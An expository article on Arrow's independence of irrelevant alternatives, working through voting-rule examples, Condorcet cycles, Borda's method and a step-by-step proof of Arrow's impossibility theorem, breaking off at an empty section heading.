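# Arrow's Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives: What It Says, What It Rules Out and How It Is Used Beyond Voting

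## Rankings, menus and rules for combining preferences

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is a condition on rules that combine the preferences of several people into one preference for the group. It requires that a group's ranking of two options depend only on how its members rank those two. The American economist Kenneth Arrow introduced it in 1950 in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*. The condition belongs to social choice theory, which List describes in *Social Choice Theory* as the study of collective decision procedures, or how the votes, preferences or judgments of individuals become those of an electorate, a committee or a society. Arrow proved that no rule can meet the condition together with a handful of other modest-looking requirements. This result, his impossibility theorem, founded the modern field. Later writers gave the same name to several conditions on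 different things, such as one person's choices or the outcome of a bargain.

### Rankings, menus and profiles

A preference ranking, in Arrow's sense, orders options from better to worse and is both complete and transitive. Complete means that for any options x and y, the person finds x at least as good as y, y at least as good as x, or both. If both hold, the person is indifferent and the options tie. If only one holds, the preference is strict. Completeness rules out being unable to compare two options, which is different from finding them equally good. Transitive means that someone who finds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, also finds x at least as good as z.

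The options can be almost anything, such as candidates in an election. Arrow had welfare economics in mind, and his options were whole states of society, described in enough detail to include who owns what, how much each person works and which statues the public has paid for. He did not assume that people rank these states selfishly. One person may consider only her own income and another how equal everyone's incomes are, and both rankings count as preferences.

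The menu is the set of options actually available on a given occasion, which may be only some of the conceivable ones. Arrow pictured rational choice as ranking every conceivable option before knowing the menu, then taking the highest-ranked option on it. Someone who ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water takes coffee when the tea has run out. If we know what such a person would choose from every pair of options, we can work out the whole ranking, and from it the choice from any larger menu.

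A profile is a list of rankings of the same options, one for each person. If one voter changes her mind about a single pair, the result is a different profile. A social welfare function is a rule that turns every admissible profile into one group ranking, which may include ties. Admissible profiles are the ones the rule has to handle, and which profiles those are is left open for now. The group ranking must be complete and transitive, like an individual's.

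Many voting rules don't produce a full ranking. An election for mayor, for example, only has to produce a winner. In lecture slides, Boutilier calls such a rule a social choice function, to distinguish it from a social welfare function. Arrow wanted a full ranking because a community chooses repeatedly, and not always from the same menu. With a ranking, it can move to the next option when its favourite is unavailable, which it couldn't do if it knew only the winner.

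### Four rules and thirteen ballots

Four voting rules recur throughout the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* defines all of them, along with many others.

Under plurality, each voter's top option receives one vote and the option with the most votes wins. Instant-runoff voting, also known as the Hare rule or ranked-choice voting, starts by counting the same first-place votes. An option with more than half of them wins. Otherwise, the counters eliminate the option with the fewest, transfer each of its ballots to the highest-ranked remaining option on that ballot, and count again until some option has a majority.

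Under pairwise majority, x beats y if more people prefer x to y than prefer y to x. An option that beats every other is a Condorcet winner, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote on voting in eighteenth-century France. His contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda favored awarding points by position. With four options, the Borda count gives three points for each first place, two for each second, one for each third and none for each last, then ranks the options by total points.

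Suppose that thirteen members of a village association have money for one project. They can build a pool, a hall, a garden or a library, and they hand in these rankings:

| Members | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | pool, library, garden, hall |
| 1 | pool, library, hall, garden |
| 4 | hall, garden, library, pool |
| 3 | garden, library, hall, pool |
| 1 | library, hall, pool, garden |

Plurality counts only first places. The pool has five, the hall four, the garden three and the library one, so the pool wins. Yet seven of the thirteen members rank the pool last, so a majority prefers each of the other three projects to it.

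A project needs seven first places to win an instant runoff, and none has that many. The library is eliminated first and its one ballot goes to the hall, which leaves the pool and the hall with five each and the garden with three. The garden is eliminated next. Its three supporters ranked the library second, but the library is already out, so their ballots also go to the hall, which beats the pool by eight votes to five.

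The garden wins under pairwise majority, beating the pool, the hall and the library by seven votes to six each. The library wins under the Borda count with 23 points, followed by the garden with 21, the hall with 18 and the pool with 16.

| Rule | Group ranking |
|---|---|
| Plurality | pool, hall, garden, library |
| Instant-runoff voting | hall, pool, garden, library |
| Pairwise majority | garden, library, hall, pool |
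| Borda count | library, garden, hall, pool |

(Instant-runoff voting strictly yields only a winner. The ranking in the table comes from reading the order of elimination backwards.)

The same thirteen ballots therefore give four different winners, even though every vote was sincere and correctly counted. The disagreement between the last two rules is the most instructive, because both use the same head-to-head contests. An option's Borda score is the total number of votes it receives across those contests. The garden wins all three of its contests with seven votes in each, for a score of 21. The library gets eight votes against the pool, nine against the hall and six in its narrow loss to the garden, for a score of 23. The results differ because Condorcet's approach counts only victories, while Borda's takes the margins into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists present-day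 defenders of both approaches.

### Condorcet's cycle

In the village, pairwise majority happened to produce a tidy ranking from the garden down to the pool. It does not always do so. Condorcet showed this in 1785, and three voters and three options are enough:

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C. If the majority preference were transitive, A would also beat C, but voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so C beats A. The majority preference is therefore a cycle, even though each voter's own ranking is transitive. Whichever option the group picks from the full menu, there is another that two of the three voters prefer.

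A group in this position can still reach a decision by voting on two options at a time, but the order of the votes determines the winner. If the group begins with A against B, A survives and loses to C. If it begins with B against C, B survives and loses to A. If it begins with C against A, C survives and loses to B. Arrow thought this mattered in practice because legislatures do decide by successive votes on pairs. He pointed to proposals for federal aid to schools before the American Congresses of his day, where the options were no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

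If every possible profile were equally likely, cycles would become more common as the number of voters and options grew, so large electorates should meet them regularly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes, however, that even small systematic departures from that assumption can make cycles much rarer. Arrow's argument does not depend on how often they occur. A rule that sometimes returns a cycle is not a social welfare function for the profiles that produce one, and a community that relies on it will have no social ordering if such a profile arises.

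Plurality and the Borda count avoid this problem with these three voters. Each option has one first place, one second and one third, so both rules return a three-way tie, which is a legitimate ranking. This might suggest that Condorcet had found a defect in only one method, and that using another would solve it.

### What else a rule should do

Arrow's other conditions have settled into a standard form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out alongside the independence condition.

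- Unrestricted domain: the rule must give an answer for every logically possible profile.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group ranking puts x above y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no dictator, that is, no person whose every strict preference is also the group's, whatever the others prefer.

Unrestricted domain requires a rule to return a ranking for every possible profile. Three options allow thirteen rankings: six without ties, six with one tied pair, and one in which all three tie. Three voters can therefore produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles. The requirement is this broad because a group normally adopts its rule before it knows what its members will want. If the group does know something about their preferences in advance, the rule need not cover every profile. For example, if people are dividing a pie and everybody cares only about the size of their own slice,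 the rule need not cover someone who prefers a smaller slice. Arrow allowed for this in 1950 by requiring the rule to cover only the admissible profiles, though in the case for which he proved his result, every ranking of the three options was admissible.

Plurality fails even weak Pareto, which seems a minimal requirement, when it is used to produce a full ranking. If everyone ranks x above y and y above z, neither y nor z gets any first places, so plurality ties them even though everyone prefers y to z. In his 1950 paper, Arrow derived weak Pareto from independence and two weaker-sounding conditions, rather than assuming it. The first was that if the group ranks x above y, and x then rises or stays put in every individual ranking while nothing else changes, the group still ranks x above y. The second was that there is no pair of options x and y for which the group can never prefer y to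 x, even if everyone does.

"Dictator" is a technical term here and does not imply power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Zelig, a character who has no opinions and adopts those of whoever sits nearest. Suppose he is on a committee of three that votes by pairwise majority. Whenever Zelig strictly prefers one option to another, so does his neighbour, and the two of them form a majority. Zelig therefore meets the definition of a dictator, although he leads nobody. This depends on a restricted domain, in which two of the three rankings always match. With an unrestricted domain, a dictator prevails even when everybody else wants the opposite, which is much closer to the ordinary meaning of the word.

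Pairwise majority satisfies these three conditions and independence. It fails only Arrow's requirement that a rule always produce a ranking.

### Why rankings and nothing else

A profile records the order of each member's preferences but not their strength. In the thirteen ballots, the one person who put the library first may badly need a quiet place to study, while the five who put the pool first may hardly care which option wins. The Borda count doesn't capture this difference either, even though it assigns points, because the step from first place to second is worth one point on every ballot.

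Arrow deliberately left out strength of preference. His 1950 paper assumes that utility, the economist's measure of how well an outcome satisfies a person, is not measurable in any way that matters for welfare economics. In his 1951 book, *Social Choice and Individual Values*, he wrote that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. Even if each person's feelings had a measurable strength, he saw no way to say how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh someone else's opposite preference. List traces this view to the neoclassical economics of Vilfredo Pareto, Lionel Robbins, John Hicks and Paul Samuelson. The economist Amartya Sen later challenged it, arguing that a planner judging people's welfare may be justified in using more than rankings. Using only rankings is easier to defend for a voting rule, which has only the ballots to work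 with.

### Arrow's question

Condorcet and Borda, and Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) a century after them, had each examined how particular voting rules behaved. That approach has no natural end, since there is always another rule to try. Economists had run into a similar problem outside voting. Nicholas Kaldor had proposed choosing state x over state y whenever those who gain under x could compensate everyone else and leave all better off than in y, but Tibor Scitovsky had shown that this test can favour x over y and y over x at once. Arrow suspected that the problems in voting and economics had a common source. He listed the properties any acceptable method would need and asked whether a rule could have them all.

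## What Arrow's condition says

Independence is the hardest of Arrow's conditions to understand. Mackie (2003), in *Democracy Defended*, quotes the political theorists Brian Barry and Russell Hardin, who wrote that "one cannot easily intuit what it means or why it matters". They suspected that this is why people so readily take it for granted when they follow a proof of the theorem. The condition itself is short, but the word "irrelevant" causes some of the confusion, and Arrow's own illustrations cause more.

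### Two statements of the condition

In his 1950 paper, Arrow called independence of irrelevant alternatives Condition 3 and stated it in terms of choices. For any set S of options, if each person orders the options in S the same way in two profiles, the group must make the same choice from S in both. The profiles may differ in how people rank the options outside S, either against each other or against the options in S. The group's choice from S is the option in S that is highest in the group ranking, or all the options that tie for highest.

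Most later writers use a pairwise version, and "Arrow's independence condition" now usually refers to this version. If each person ranks x and y the same way in two profiles, the group ranking of x and y is the same in both.

Condorcet's three voters provide a test. The first column below repeats their rankings, and in the second only B has moved.

| Voter | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
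| 1 | A, B, C | B, A, C |
| 2 | B, C, A | C, A, B |
| 3 | C, A, B | B, C, A |

Voter 1 prefers A to C in both profiles, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A in both. A rule that satisfies the condition must therefore rank A and C the same way each time. Pairwise majority does, since C beats A by two votes to one in both profiles. The Borda count violates the condition because it ties all three options at three points in the first profile but ranks C above A in the second, by three points to two.

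A single profile, such as the village's thirteen ballots, cannot violate the condition, because a violation requires comparing the results from two profiles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore classes independence as an "interprofile" condition. Weak Pareto, by contrast, can fail on a single profile.

Condition 3 covers sets of any size, but it is equivalent to the pairwise form as long as the group always chooses the top of a group ranking. To derive the pairwise form from Condition 3, let S contain just x and y. The group chooses x alone if it ranks x higher, y alone if it ranks y higher, and both if they tie. Each ranking leads to a different choice, so if the choice cannot change between two profiles, neither can the ranking of x and y.

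Now suppose that the pairwise form holds and that each person ranks some larger set S the same way in two profiles. Each person then ranks every pair in S the same way in both, so by the pairwise form the group does too. The group's ranking of all of S is therefore the same in both profiles, and so is its choice from S. Blin (1976) observes in *How Relevant Are 'Irrelevant' Alternatives* that it is enough to consider pairs when choices come from a ranking.

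The equivalence does not hold without a group ranking. A committee might settle every choice between two options by majority vote, and every choice among three or more by Borda points counted over all the options on the ballots. Its choice from a pair would depend only on how members rank those two options, but its choice from a larger set could also depend on how they rank options outside it, which Condition 3 forbids.

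Without the condition, a rule for three voters and three options could assign a group ranking to each of the 2,197 possible profiles separately. With it, the rule has far fewer verdicts to set. Each voter can prefer A to C, prefer C to A or be indifferent, so three voters can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations of preferences on A and C. The condition requires one verdict on A and C for each combination, wherever the voters place B. The same holds for A and B and for B and C, so three lists of 27 verdicts describe the entire rule. Arrow concluded that every method that meets the condition is, in a generalized sense, a form of voting, because the group's decision between x and y depends only on who prefers x, who prefers y and who is indifferent.

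The verdicts can be almost anything. Pairwise majority meets the condition, and so do dictatorship and a perverse rule that ranks x above y whenever most people prefer y. Other requirements have to exclude rules like these, and the requirement that the result be a ranking has to make the three lists consistent with each other.

### Arrow's Borda example

Arrow's illustration uses the Borda count, with four points for a first place, three for a second, two for a third and one for a fourth. Two voters rank the four candidates in the order x, y, z, w, and a third ranks them z, w, x, y. The top row of the table gives the result.

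| Situation | x | y | z | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ballots | 10 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| y deleted, the other three rescored | 7 | – | 7 | 4 |
| y kept, but last on every ballot | 10 | 3 | 10 | 7 |

At first x beats z by 10 points to 8. Arrow then deletes y and scores the remaining candidates with three, two and one points, which leaves x and z tied at 7. He thought it plainly wrong that deleting y should change the result, especially since all three voters prefer x to y.

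On each of the first two ballots, y is ranked between x and z, so x gains two points over z when y is included and only one when y is removed. On the third ballot, z is two points ahead of x either way. Removing y therefore reduces x's total lead over z from 4 − 2 = 2 to 2 − 2 = 0.

Removing y does not strictly violate Condition 3, because it changes the number of candidates. A violation does occur if y stays in the race and the first two voters move it to the bottom of their ballots, where the third voter had already put it. The first two voters then rank the candidates x, z, w, y, and x and z tie at 10 points. All three voters still order x, z and w as before, but the group now ranks x and z level instead of x above z.

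### The candidate who dies after polling

Arrow introduced the condition with a story about an election. The voters file complete rankings, and then one of the candidates dies. Surely, he argued, the officials should blot out the dead candidate's name on every ballot and work out the winner from the order of the remaining names. If they did anything else, the result could depend on whether the candidate happened to die before or after polling day. Arrow then restated this principle as Condition 3. (In the 1963 edition of his book he added a separate argument, that nobody can observe preferences among options that are not available.)

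Several readers objected that the candidate's death shrinks the menu and leaves the ballots unchanged, whereas Condition 3 keeps the menu fixed and varies the ballots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the example does not seem to illustrate the condition. Blin credits the economist Charles Plott and the philosopher Bengt Hansson with noticing the problem. Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused his own condition with another. In the same year Ray distinguished Arrow's condition from others that economists and psychologists had been calling by similar names. Bordes and Tideman defended Arrow in 1991, and Holliday and Pacuit were still discussing the dispute in 2020, in an appendix on "Arrow's alleged confusion".

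Arrow's story is better than its critics allow, because it compares two dates of death. If candidate y dies before polling day, nobody ranks y, and the result can depend only on how the voters rank the survivors. If the result has to be the same when y dies the day after polling, it must again depend only on how they rank the survivors, even though their ballots now include y. This is Condition 3, with the survivors as the set S. Arrow also recognized the difference between changing the set of alternatives and changing preferences. Later in the same part of the 1950 paper, he remarks that Condition 3 supposes "a fixed set of alternatives" and concerns variations in people's values.

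The argument needs two things that the formal theory does not supply. First, it needs a rule that covers elections with different lists of candidates, whereas a social welfare function ranks a single fixed set of options. Second, it must assume that voters would rank the remaining candidates in the same order whether or not y was running. Blin doubted that they would, at least on their ballots, because voters who rank strategically consider who else is running. If they do, a candidate's death before polling day changes the rankings voters submit for the remaining candidates as well as the list of candidates.

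The story and the Borda example also count against different ways of using Borda's method. Officials could add up the points once, from the original ballots, and elect the surviving candidate with the most. In Arrow's example, x would then beat z by 10 to 8 if y died after the poll, but tie with z if y died before it. Arrow wanted to exclude this dependence on when a candidate dies, and the method breaks Condition 3. Alternatively, the officials could delete y from the ballots and count again. Then x and z would tie whether y died before or after the poll, and the method would satisfy Condition 3 for every set of survivors, because each count would use only the rankings of candidates still in the race. But there would be no single group ranking behind the officials' choices, since x ranks above z when y is alive and level with z when y is dead.

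### When the menu changes

Economists have a separate condition, contraction consistency, for changes of menu. It requires that an option chosen from a menu is still chosen from any smaller menu that contains it. If x would win among four candidates, x should still win or share first place after y withdraws. In work on one person's choices, the condition is also called Sen's property alpha or Chernoff's condition.

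A group that always chooses the highest available option in a single ranking satisfies contraction consistency, because the highest of four options is also the highest of any three that include it. Arrow therefore did not need to impose contraction consistency separately. He explained that requiring a group ranking already links the group's choices from different sets of options when its members' preferences stay the same.

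Contraction consistency does not imply Arrow's condition. Suppose a club calculates Borda scores over all the candidates, keeps those scores when candidates withdraw, and chooses the highest-ranked candidate available. In Arrow's example, the scores rank the candidates x, z, y, w. Another candidate's withdrawal can never make the winner lose, because the order is fixed. Yet the club violates Arrow's condition, because x leads z on the original ballots but ties with z if y is moved to the bottom.

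Arrow's condition does not imply contraction consistency either. Suppose a group chooses the smallest set of options such that each member beats every option outside the set by majority vote. If one option beats all the others, the group chooses that option alone. The group's choice from S depends only on the majority votes between members of S, so Condition 3 holds. With Condorcet's three voters, the majority votes form a cycle, and the group chooses A, B and C together from the full menu. If C drops out, A beats B by two votes to one and the group chooses A alone. B is chosen from the full menu but not from the smaller one, so contraction consistency fails.

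The Borda count behaves the same way when scores are recalculated for each menu. In the village, the library wins when all four projects are available, but if only the library and the garden remain, the garden wins by seven votes to six. Arrow's own example is milder, since x still ties for first after y is removed. It violates the requirement of a single ranking but not contraction consistency.

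### What the condition leaves open

An option can be "irrelevant" in Arrow's sense even if it is available and popular. In a race among three strong candidates, each is irrelevant to the comparison between the other two. Blin suggested "independence of preferences for irrelevant alternatives" as a more accurate name, because the condition restricts the effect of how people rank the other options and does not concern whether those options are present.

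Osborne (1976), in *Irrelevant Alternatives and Social Welfare*, divided the condition into three requirements. The group's ordering of any set of social states must depend only on individual tastes (individualism), only on people's preference orderings (ordinalism), and not on states outside the set (localism). The condition's name suggests only localism, and Arrow's profiles already guarantee ordinalism.

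The individualism in Arrow's condition does not require welfarism, the doctrine that only preferences count in judging a social state. For any one pair of states, only preferences differ between profiles, so only they can change the verdict. But verdicts can still differ from one pair to another because of what the states are like.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difference with two cases of redistribution. In the first, Peter is very rich, Paul is very poor, and a little of Peter's money would go to Paul. In the second, Peter is poor and Paul is rich, but the money would still go from Peter to Paul. Each man wants more money for himself, so Paul favors both transfers and Peter opposes both. Their preferences are the same in the two cases, although the first transfer reduces inequality and the second increases it.

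Arrow's condition permits a society to approve the transfer to Paul when he is poor and reject it when he is rich, because the two cases involve different pairs of states. Strong neutrality forbids this. It requires the group to rank x and y the same way it ranks z and w whenever people's preferences between x and y have the same pattern as their preferences between z and w, in the same profile or in different ones. Strong neutrality implies Arrow's condition but is much more demanding. The economist Paul Samuelson, discussing a similar case, thought one need not be much of an egalitarian to be "speechless at this requirement".

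A slip in the wording can also produce a condition that is too strong. Some writers require that if the same people find x at least as good as y in two profiles, then the group finds x at least as good as y in both or in neither. Unlike the pairwise form, which it resembles, this condition does not distinguish people who strictly prefer x to y from people who are indifferent. Suppose a town adopts a reform if everyone strictly prefers it, and otherwise strictly prefers the status quo. Everyone finds the reform at least as good as the status quo both when they all strictly prefer it and when they are all indifferent, so the faulty version forbids the town to treat these two cases differently. Arrow's condition permits it because people rank the two options differently in each case.

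### Condorcet's complaint about Borda

Arrow was not the first to have the idea. The political scientist Iain McLean wrote about Arrow's predecessors in *Independence of irrelevant alternatives before Arrow* (1995), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites his later work, from 2003, for a first statement of the condition in Condorcet's book of 1785. But in a more recent survey, *Precursors to Public Choice* (2019), McLean calls the 1785 passage "deeply obscure" and finds the clear version in an example with 81 voters and three candidates that Condorcet devised in 1788.

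| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 30 | Peter, Paul, Jack |
| 1 | Peter, Jack, Paul |
| 29 | Paul, Peter, Jack |
| 10 | Paul, Jack, Peter |
| 10 | Jack, Peter, Paul |
| 1 | Jack, Paul, Peter |

Peter beats Paul by 41 votes to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, so he is the Condorcet winner. But the Borda count gives Paul 109 points, Peter 101 and Jack 33. Condorcet objected that the points method confuses votes comparing Peter and Paul with votes comparing either of them to Jack. He wrote that the method was bound to lead to error as long as it relied on "irrelevant factors" to judge between Peter and Paul.

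Condorcet was comparing two methods on one profile, so his figures alone do not show a violation of Arrow's condition, but one change to the profile is enough to show it. If the ten voters who rank Paul first, Jack second and Peter third move Jack to last place, Peter gains ten points and passes Paul by 111 to 109, even though none of the 81 voters has changed how they rank Peter against Paul.

Blin reconstructs the reasoning behind the complaint. Condorcet treated a ranking of x above y and y above z as three elementary statements: x is better than y, y is better than z, and x is better than z. In an election with two candidates, the votes comparing them decide the result. Condorcet wanted the same to hold with more candidates, so that the result between x and y would depend only on the statements comparing x and y.

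Blin also believes that Condorcet's main motive was to stop voters from gaining by misreporting their preferences. Condorcet did point out how easily voters could manipulate the Borda count, and Borda replied that his system was only for honest men. But in the 1788 passage Condorcet gives a different reason, which is that irrelevant votes produce the wrong answer even when everyone is sincere.

The Institut de France, which replaced the old Academy of Sciences, soon experienced this manipulation in its own elections. It adopted the Borda count for electing members in 1796 and dropped it in 1800. P. C. F. Daunou, who later held office there, recorded that voters had begun placing their favorites' strongest rivals at the bottom of their lists.

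The idea was then forgotten for most of the next 150 years, until Huntington rediscovered its importance in 1938. Arrow learned of Condorcet's example only in 1990, when he saw a draft translation. According to McLean, Arrow was surprised that someone had anticipated him by almost two hundred years, but correctly pointed out that Condorcet had never turned the idea into a formal condition.

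## How the condition leads to Arrow's impossibility theorem

Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of people, two or more. By Arrow's theorem, no social welfare function can then satisfy unrestricted domain, weak Pareto, independence and non-dictatorship together. Equivalently, any rule that returns a ranking for every profile, respects unanimous strict preferences and satisfies independence has a dictator.

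Arrow kept his 1950 proof short by giving it for two people and three options, and remarked that the result holds for any number of people. Rajsbaum and Raventós-Pujol (2026) show in *A Combinatorial Topology Approach to Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* that this smallest case implies the general theorem.

The proof below works for any finite number of people. A coalition is any set of the people whose preferences count. It is decisive if, whenever all its members strictly prefer one option to another, the group ranking puts that option higher, whatever anyone else prefers. By weak Pareto, the coalition of everyone is decisive. A dictator is a person who forms a decisive coalition alone. The proof starts with the coalition of everyone and finds smaller decisive coalitions until only one person is left.

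### A coalition that wins once is decisive

Suppose that for one pair of alternatives, x and y, in one profile, every member of a coalition prefers x to y, everyone else prefers y to x, and the group ranking puts x above y. Then the coalition is decisive.

To see why, take two more options, a and b, and a profile in which every member of the coalition ranks the options a, x, y, b from best to worst. Everyone else ranks a above x and ranks y above both x and b, but may order a and b either way. The rankings y, b, a, x and y, a, b, x both fit. Unrestricted domain requires the rule to return a ranking for this profile, and the other conditions determine part of that ranking.

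| Group ranking | Reason |
|---|---|
| x above y | Independence: everyone ranks x and y as they did when the coalition won |
| a above x | Weak Pareto: everyone prefers a to x |
| y above b | Weak Pareto: everyone prefers y to b |
| a above b | Transitivity: a is above x, x is above y, and y is above b |
| a above b in every profile where the whole coalition prefers a to b | Independence: the others were free to order a and b in any way |

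The last line relies on independence. Given any profile in which the whole coalition prefers a to b, we can construct ours so that everyone else orders a and b as they do in that profile. The two profiles then agree on a and b, so independence requires the same group ranking of a and b in both.

With only three options, the same argument works with shorter rankings. Let the coalition rank x, y, z while everyone else puts y above both x and z. The group ranks x above y by independence and y above z by weak Pareto, so it ranks x above z. Now let the coalition rank z, x, y while everyone else puts both z and y above x. The group ranks z above x and x above y, so it ranks z above y. In both cases the others may rank the new pair either way, so independence again extends the result to every profile in which the coalition ranks that pair the same way.

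A coalition that wins on one pair therefore also wins on any pair formed by replacing one of the two options with a third. If it can secure x over y, it can secure x over z, then y over z, then y over x. Further replacements extend this to every remaining pair.

### A decisive coalition can always shrink

Take a decisive coalition of two or more people and divide it into two parts, the reds and the blues. Consider this profile:

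| People | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Reds | x, y, z |
| Blues | y, z, x |
| Everyone else | z, x, y |

These are the three rankings from Condorcet's cycle. The reds and blues together are decisive and all prefer y to z, so the group ranks y above z. The next step depends on where the group ranks x.

If the group ranks x above z, the reds have won against all opposition, because nobody else prefers x to z. They are therefore decisive. If the group does not rank x above z, it must rank y above x, because it ranks y above z. Only the blues prefer y to x, so they have won against all opposition and are decisive. In either case, part of the coalition is decisive on its own.

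This argument produces a win in only one profile. Independence then extends the win to every profile, by the first and last lines of the earlier table.

We now start with the coalition of everyone and keep dividing. Each division leaves a smaller decisive coalition, so with a finite number of people the process must end with one person (ten halvings are enough for 1,000 people). That person is a dictator, which completes the proof.

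Under pairwise majority voting, nobody has this power, and the result can be a cycle. Let voter 1 be the reds, voter 2 the blues and voter 3 everyone else. Voters 1 and 2 form a majority for y over z. To complete a ranking, either voter 1 would have to defeat the other two on x over z, or voter 2 would have to defeat the other two on y over x. Majority voting allows neither, so z beats x and x beats y, which completes the cycle.

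The number of people has to be finite because otherwise the divisions might never end. *Dictatorial profiles* (Bonifacio, 2026) cites a 1972 paper by Kirman and Sondermann for the point that an infinite society need not have an individual dictator.

### What independence contributes

Under independence, the result for a pair of options in one profile also holds in every other profile where each voter ranks that pair the same way. Without it, a coalition can win on the pair in one profile and lose in another, even if nobody has changed their mind about the two options.

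Suppose three voters use the Borda count to rank four options. Voter 1 ranks them x, z, w, y, while voters 2 and 3 both rank them y, x, z, w. Then x beats y by seven points to six, although only voter 1 prefers it. If voter 1 switches to x, y, z, w, then y beats x by eight points to seven. Every voter still ranks x and y in the same order as before, but x no longer wins, so the proof cannot begin.

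Bonifacio's own proof uses independence differently. It assumes strict rankings and turns any result that does not come from a dictator into a violation of weak Pareto. We can see the central step in the village's thirteen ballots. The Borda ranking there was library, garden, hall, pool, which no member had submitted. Suppose that a rule satisfying independence returned this ranking, and that the eight members who had not put the pool first then changed their ballots:

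| Members | Old ranking | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | hall, garden, library, pool | hall, pool, garden, library |
| 3 | garden, library, hall, pool | garden, hall, pool, library |
| 1 | library, hall, pool, garden | hall, pool, library, garden |

None of them has changed how they order the library and the garden, the garden and the hall, or the hall and the pool, so independence keeps the library above the garden, the garden above the hall, and the hall above the pool. By transitivity, the library is still above the pool. But all thirteen members now prefer the pool to the library, because the other five already ranked it first, so the rule violates weak Pareto. The Borda count avoids this only by violating independence. On the new ballots, it gives the pool 28 points and the library 11.

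Bonifacio shows that such a rearrangement is possible whenever the group ranking differs from every individual's. When rankings are strict, independence and weak Pareto therefore require the group ranking to always match some individual's ranking. The rest of the proof shows that it is always the same individual's.

D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, shows how few rules the conditions leave. Three voters with strict rankings of three options can produce 216 profiles, and there are more than 10^168 ways to assign a strict group ranking to each profile. Independence, weak Pareto and a few simple consequences of transitivity reduce these to eight candidates. Three are dictatorships and one is majority rule. Unless everyone agrees, one of the other four adopts the minority's preference, and each of the remaining three reverses a particular voter's preference.

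Each of the five candidate rules without a dictator produces a cycle for some set of rankings. Take the rule that contradicts voter 1 whenever the voters disagree. Suppose voter 1 ranks z, y, x, voter 2 ranks y, z, x, and voter 3 ranks z, x, y. The voters disagree about x and y and about y and z, so the rule reverses voter 1's preferences and puts x above y and y above z. But all three voters prefer z to x, so the rule must also put z above x, which completes the cycle. D'Antoni gives a procedure for constructing such rankings for any non-dictatorial rule with three or more voters.

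Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, extend this approach to rankings with ties. They also prove that some profile produces a cycle through all the options, in which some steps may be ties but at least one is strict. Such a cycle leaves no overall first place, whereas a cycle among only three of ten options might still leave a fourth that beats all the others.

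### Dropping one condition

Each of Arrow's requirements is necessary for the theorem, because some rule satisfies all the others.

| Requirement dropped | A rule that survives |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Pairwise majority with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences |
| The result must be a ranking | Pairwise majority |
| Weak Pareto | The same fixed ranking for every profile |
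| Non-dictatorship | One person's ranking, whatever the others prefer |
| Independence | The Borda count |

With only two options, pairwise majority satisfies all the conditions. Of the entries in the table, a fixed ranking and a dictatorship are of little use, and weaker forms of independence are a separate subject. That leaves restricting the profiles and requiring less than a full ranking.

Preferences are single-peaked if we can place the options along a line so that each person has a favorite and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three bears sharing a pot of porridge. Papa ranks the temperatures hot, warm, cold; Mama ranks them cold, warm, hot; and Baby ranks them warm, hot, cold. They disagree about the best temperature, but their preferences are all single-peaked along the line from cold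 to hot. Warm beats both hot and cold by two votes to one, and hot beats cold by two to one, so the majority ranking is warm, hot, cold.

The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that pairwise majority voting always produces a ranking if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked along the same line. The winner is the favorite of the median voter, the one whose favorite has as many other voters' favorites on one side as on the other. The median voter and everyone whose favorite lies further right prefer this option to anything on its left, and together they are a majority. The same reasoning applies to options on its right.

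Condorcet's three rankings cannot fit on a line, because each option comes last for somebody and voters with single-peaked preferences never rank the middle option last. The village's ballots don't fit on one either, since the hall, the garden and the pool each come last on some ballot. Pairwise majority still ranked the four projects without a cycle, so single-peaked preferences are sufficient but not necessary to avoid one.

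An even number of voters causes a smaller problem. Suppose one voter ranks C, A, B and another ranks B, C, A. Both rankings are single-peaked along the line B, C, A. Majority voting ties A with B and B with C, but both voters prefer C to A, so the ties are not transitive. Adding a "phantom" voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking, an idea Hervé Moulin introduced in 1980, solves this by making the total odd. Independence still holds because the phantom's ballot is the same in every profile.

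How far this way out applies depends on the options. Temperatures or possible costs of a project can plausibly be placed along a line, but this is less plausible for a choice between a hall and a garden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites 2013 evidence from List and colleagues that deliberation sometimes brings people's preferences closer to a single-peaked pattern.

The other possibility is to require transitivity for strict group preferences but not for ties. Amartya Sen showed in 1969 that this is compatible with Arrow's remaining conditions. For example, a group could rank one option above another only if everyone strictly prefers it, and treat the two as tied if there is no such agreement. This rule has no dictator, but a single objector can turn any strict group preference into a tie.

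Allan Gibbard proved that every rule of this kind, which allows non-transitive ties, has an oligarchy, a set of people whose shared strict preferences decide the ranking. If all of them strictly prefer x to y, the whole group ranks x above y. Each member also holds a veto, because the group cannot rank y above x if even one member strictly prefers x to y. The oligarchy may include everyone, as in the example, or only one person, who is then a dictator.

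### Doing without weak Pareto

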